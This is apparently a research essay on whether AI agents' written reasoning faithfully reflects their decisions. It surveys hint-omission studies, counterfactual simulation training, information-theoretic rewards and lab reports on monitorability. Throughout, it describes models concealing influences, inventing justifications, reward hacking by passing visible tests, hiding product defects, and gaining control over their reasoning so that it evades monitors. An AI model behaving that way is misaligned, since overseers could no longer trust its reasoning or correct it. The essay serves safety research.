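An agent can claim "this customer is a member" in any conversation without checking. If most customers are members, a verifier that scores chances of success will usually reward the claim. If the result for multiplication carries over to agents, training would make this claim more common, while a misreading of the rules for one unusual product would tend to become rarer. A developer with time for only a few audits should therefore start with unsupported claims that fit almost any conversation.

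## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The third condition, that the agent's answer depends on its written reasoning, could fail even if the verifier makes no mistakes and the model never exploits it. Step scores cannot test this condition. Even the exact program that Arunkumar and colleagues used scores the reasons a model gives against the access rules, so it cannot show whether those reasons led the model to its answer.

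In Run P, a variation on the refund case, the customer begins by writing that somebody at the shop has already promised a refund, and the agent decides to give one before reading any records. It then looks up the order, the rules and the membership, calculates the 45 days and writes the same sentences as in Run A. Every step is correct, every claim has a source, and the refund is the right result. FaithRL and ordinary GRPO would both reward Run P exactly as they reward Run A. As with guessing, outcome rewards discourage deciding early on the basis of a claimed promise only if some customers in training claim promises but aren't entitled to a refund.

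An early decision is not necessarily a problem. The lookup still mattered if the agent would have refused the refund after finding that the customer was not a member. If it would have issued the refund anyway, the reasoning only justifies a decision the agent made on other grounds. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention.

### Three kinds of test

One test is to remove or alter part of the reasoning and let the model continue, as in the earlier example of changing the membership to "not a member". Deleting only the sentence about the membership from Run P would reveal little, because the agent could still read the lookup result in the record.

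Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a graded version of this test. They cut off a chain of thought at successive points, sample continuations from each, and measure how much each span of text changes the probability of the model's final answer. Math-Shepherd also samples continuations, but compares them with the correct answer instead of the model's own. A span counts as consequential if it very probably shifts the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 41.9% of the chains of thought by GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, contained at least one such span. On ethical judgements by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, only 15.0% did. The other chains of thought may still have affected the answer, since many small shifts can add up.

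Another test is to add a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the reasoning should mention the hint. For example, an agent might refuse a refund to a non-member, then grant it when the same customer mentions having been promised one. Reasoning that cites only the shop's rules would be unfaithful. The test covers only the influence of the added hint, so a model can pass it and still omit other influences from its reasoning.

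Researchers can also test whether the reasoning helps a reader predict the model's answer to a changed question. A reader of Run P would expect the agent to refuse the refund if the membership list showed "not a member". If the agent would still issue it, the reasoning has misled the reader. This test gives useful evidence about what caused the answer, but it does not show how the model computed it.

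None of these tests measures whether the steps logically support the answer, which *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also calls faithfulness. In that paper, Llama models quickly reached near-perfect training rewards with reasoning that often did not justify the answers, and then did poorly on new problems. Steps that do not support an answer suggest that something else produced it, but steps that do support it, as in Run P, may or may not have produced it.

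### Hints that models do not mention

In a study published in April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and added hints such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]". When a hint had influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude's chain of thought 25% of the time and in R1's 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included information from unauthorized access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

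The researchers suspected that the models had little need for written reasoning on these questions. They expected that training on harder tasks would make a model rely on its reasoning more and so report hints more often. They used outcome rewards to train an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the rate of mentioning hints at first rose by 63% relative to its starting level, then levelled off at 28%. On GPQA, it rose by 41% and levelled off at 20%. Despite much more training, the model still left out most of the hints it used.

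In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented a justification instead. In one example, a model wrote a long argument that fish increases the risk of cancer. A step verifier could catch that argument because its claims are false. It would have more trouble when the hint is correct, because the model can then justify its answer with true statements.

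The study used artificial hints and questions that the models could answer without much written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down the considerations it uses. Later research has often measured monitorability, which is how well a reader can identify aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Monitorability is a weaker property than causal faithfulness, because reasoning can reveal that an agent is about to break a rule without revealing everything that led it to do so. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions.

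In that study, longer chains of thought were usually more monitorable, whereas in Anthropic's, the unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones. Length alone is a poor sign of faithfulness, but the findings are compatible, because a model that thinks for longer can reveal more on average and still write a long justification when it follows a hint.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training with outcome rewards can raise monitorability, but that the gain depends on the training data. Tasks of medium difficulty helped, while excessively hard ones brought negligible gains. Allowing longer contexts during training could reduce the gain even when the model's performance improved. The study also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on earlier text when it writes each token. More monitorable models often gave less weight to the reasoning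 when writing the answer, and more weight to the question when writing both. This suggests that reasoning can become easier to monitor without the answer relying on it more, although attention is only a rough guide to causes.

### Training reasoning to predict behaviour

The third kind of test can also serve as a reward. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a language model for reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict what the first would do in a different case. Their method, CST, has five stages.

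1. The researchers create pairs of questions. In the hint version, one question contains a hint and its counterpart does not. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking for the least of something instead of the most.
2. The model answers both questions, writing out its reasoning.
3. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the answer to the counterpart. The reasoning scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For comparison, a simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning.
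4. If the reasoning scores 0, the model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Successful versions become positive examples, and the misleading originals become negative ones.
5. Training makes the positive examples more likely and the negative ones less likely. Stages 2 to 5 then repeat, for up to six rounds.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, the training loss for a pair of examples is

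L = −R log p(positive example) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(negative example))

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the reasoning and answer. The weight R depends on whether reading the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

Suppose a non-member asks for a refund after 45 days and mentions a promise. The agent issues the refund, but would refuse without the promise. If the agent writes that the 60-day limit applies, the simulator will predict a refund in both cases, and the reasoning scores 0. If the agent writes that the 30-day limit has passed but the promise justifies an exception, the simulator will correctly predict a refusal without the promise. The agent can't earn the reward by citing the promise every time, because the simulator would then predict wrongly when the promise changed nothing.

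The main reported gains are 35 points with hints and 2 points on general questions, but they use different measures. The 35-point gain is in the geometric mean of two rates: the share of hint-influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. The 2-point gain is in accuracy. More detailed results still show a large difference between the two settings.

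With hints, GPT-OSS-120B gained 31 to 48 points on four datasets. In one of them, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The simulator's detection rate on SNLI rose from 12% to 87%, with less than 3% false alarms. Predictions made without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning text.

On general questions, reading the model's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy on SNLI by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterwards. On ethical questions about justice, the gain rose from 1.5 to 3.0 points. On two other datasets, the simulator improved just as much without the reasoning, so the model's answers had become more predictable but its reasoning had not become more informative. Hase and Potts had chosen questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed, which made prediction difficult. Even so, the method is much better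 at teaching a model to report a known kind of influence than at making its reasoning a general guide to its behaviour. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the two settings.

Rewriting accounts for much of the method's efficiency. With it, training reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning on the same reward took more than ten hours. Rewriting also worked better on unfamiliar hints (81% compared with about 67%) and did not make the reasoning longer. With instructions alone, two large models scored 25 and 35 points lower than they did after CST, even with the best prompts, which included one that described the test.

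The method does not assess whether an influence was a good one. In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's last donut, and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agrees and justifies the answer by calling the act minor. After training, it gives the same answer, but reasons that people would typically consider the act unacceptable and that it will adjust its response "to align with your perspective". This shows the reader that the user's suggestion decided the answer.

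CST improved the score much less for hints against an answer, such as a fake comment that marks an option as incorrect. That score rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. Hints against an answer changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as hints in favour (22%). Hase and Potts suggest that the models' trouble with negation may be responsible for the smaller improvement. An agent trained this way might report that a promise led it to issue a refund, but fail to report that a note calling the customer difficult led it to refuse one.

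### Training reasoning to be informative about the output

Anwar and colleagues use neither hints nor a simulator. Their reward measures how much a chain of thought raises the probability of the output that followed it, compared with other chains of thought for the same task. For attempt i, with prompt x, reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, the reward is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

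Here n is the number of attempts, |oᵢ| is the length of the output, and π is the probability the model itself assigns. The average of the bracketed term estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, or how much reading one reveals about the other.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each refund run ends in a one-word decision. Given the reasoning from Run A or B, the model issues a refund with probability 0.9. Given the reasoning from Run C or D, it refuses with probability 0.9. Each decision has an average probability of 0.5 across the four chains of thought, so every run scores log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. An agent that had already settled on a refund, as in Run P, might issue it with probability 0.95 regardless of the reasoning, so each of its runs would score log(0.95/0.95) = 0.

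The reward can therefore distinguish Run P from Run A, which step scores cannot. But the lookup in Run A, the invented membership in Run B and the wrong refusals all earn the same reward, because it measures whether the reasoning determines the decision, regardless of whether either is right.

An informative chain of thought can also be a justification. An agent might choose a refund in its first sentence and spend the rest defending that choice, and the text would still predict the output. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar and colleagues proved that mutual information is necessary for useful monitoring but not sufficient. If O is the output, Z the reasoning, X the prompt and Y the property that a monitor looks for, then

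I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The training objective raises the left side, but the monitor relies on the first term on the right. For example, if Y is whether a refund broke the rules, the reasoning could raise the second term by predicting the exact wording of the message to the customer. It could do this without revealing anything about Y.

The newer method caps the rewards of the most informative chains of thought, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which output it produces from a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary sentences meanings that only it could interpret.

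The researchers tested the method on a customer-service model already trained to hide product defects and disguise its reasoning. The method reduced the model's denials of defects from 55.6% of cases to 24.5%. A monitor that read the reasoning detected 39.5% of the denials before the method was applied and 93.1% of the remaining ones afterwards. A second experiment used a coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests without solving the task and to conceal this. The share of its programs that also passed a hidden test rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and the monitor's detection rate for cheating rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead brought the detection rate to only 3.9%.

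These gains come partly from changes in behaviour, since the models cheated and lied less often. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement. They use revelation for cases where the model behaves the same way but its reasoning is more honest about what it does. Both occurred here, and both are useful.

The evidence for causal faithfulness is weaker. In the two tests above, cutting the reasoning short affected the outcome more after training than before. On three safety benchmarks, monitors got better at predicting unsafe answers, but the measured causal influence of the reasoning did not increase. For GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond, the share of chains of thought with a consequential span rose from 41.9% (95% interval 34.8–49.0%) to at most 45.5% (38.4–52.5%). These intervals overlap so much that the rise could be due to chance.

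### Should developers reward reasoning text?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak and colleagues, describes the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning as potentially fragile. Researchers who share this concern warn that training pressure on reasoning text can make it look better without changing the underlying behaviour. Most step rewards for reasoning in this literature apply such pressure, while methods that score only tool calls or final states, such as DeepTool, apply less.

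Results from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), are direct evidence for the concern. In a small experiment with training pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

The amount of grading pressure on the reasoning probably matters. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had added. OpenAI generally leaves reasoning ungraded, arguing that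 a model then has no reason to hide its thinking and that training favours whatever thinking helps it reach a good answer.

Anwar and colleagues believe that developers can reward reasoning safely if they choose the right reward. Their reward involves no monitor, so training does not direct the model towards evading a particular one. Bakker and Anwar (2026) make this a main argument for the method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a summary of the research. CST does use a model as a judge, but it compares the judge's prediction with what the trained model does.

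The disagreement arises partly because different rewards measure different things. Suppose the agent in Run P would issue the refund regardless of what was on the membership list. It could explain its decision in two ways.

| What the reward favours | "The list shows a membership, so 60 days apply" | "The customer was promised a refund, so I will issue one" |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing content: a judge approves of the text | High | Low |
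| Evidence support: records confirm the claims | High | Low, because no record confirms the promise |
| Predictive content: a reader can tell what the agent would do in other cases | Low, because it suggests that the agent would refuse a non-member | High |

Under the first two rewards, the agent gains by writing the first sentence and keeping its habit. Rewarding evidence support is still the better of the two because it at least requires the agent to find real records. To earn a reward for predictive content, the agent has to mention the promise or start acting on the membership list. Only acting on the list would satisfy both evidence support and predictive content, which is a good reason to combine them. Neither Hase and Potts nor Anwar and colleagues tested this combination.

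Predictive rewards still put optimization pressure on the written reasoning, and a model might learn to exploit the simulator. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can rule out manipulation. On GPQA, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its reasoning after accounting for length. They have not established how well the gains hold up under further training or deliberate evasion. Their experiments also cover only a single chain of thought followed by an output, leaving agents that take many steps to future work.

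### What makes reasoning less revealing

Written reasoning can become less informative even if nobody rewards or penalises it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines four influences: the initial training on large amounts of text, the model's architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models. The two proxies it uses to measure their effects are how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control its reasoning text when instructed to.

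Models with lower perplexity, which predict ordinary text better, could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

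The first proxy bears on the third condition because if a model can work out an answer internally, the answer need not depend on what the model writes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be more capable without written reasoning. This is a difficult trade-off for developers, because better text prediction is a basic goal of training.

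The second proxy matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request would presumably find it easier to write whatever a step verifier rewards. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported more reassuring results. When told, for example, to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words in their reasoning, the 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's control by more than a factor of ten, whereas the November study found that it can increase control. The effect may therefore depend on the model and its training tasks.

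The UK's AI Security Institute has reached a conclusion similar to OpenAI's from its own pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Agents are easier to check in one respect than models that only answer questions. A capable agent can compare 45 days with a 60-day limit without writing anything down, but it has to look up whether a particular customer is a member. Changing the lookup result is therefore a useful test even if the written reasoning reveals nothing.
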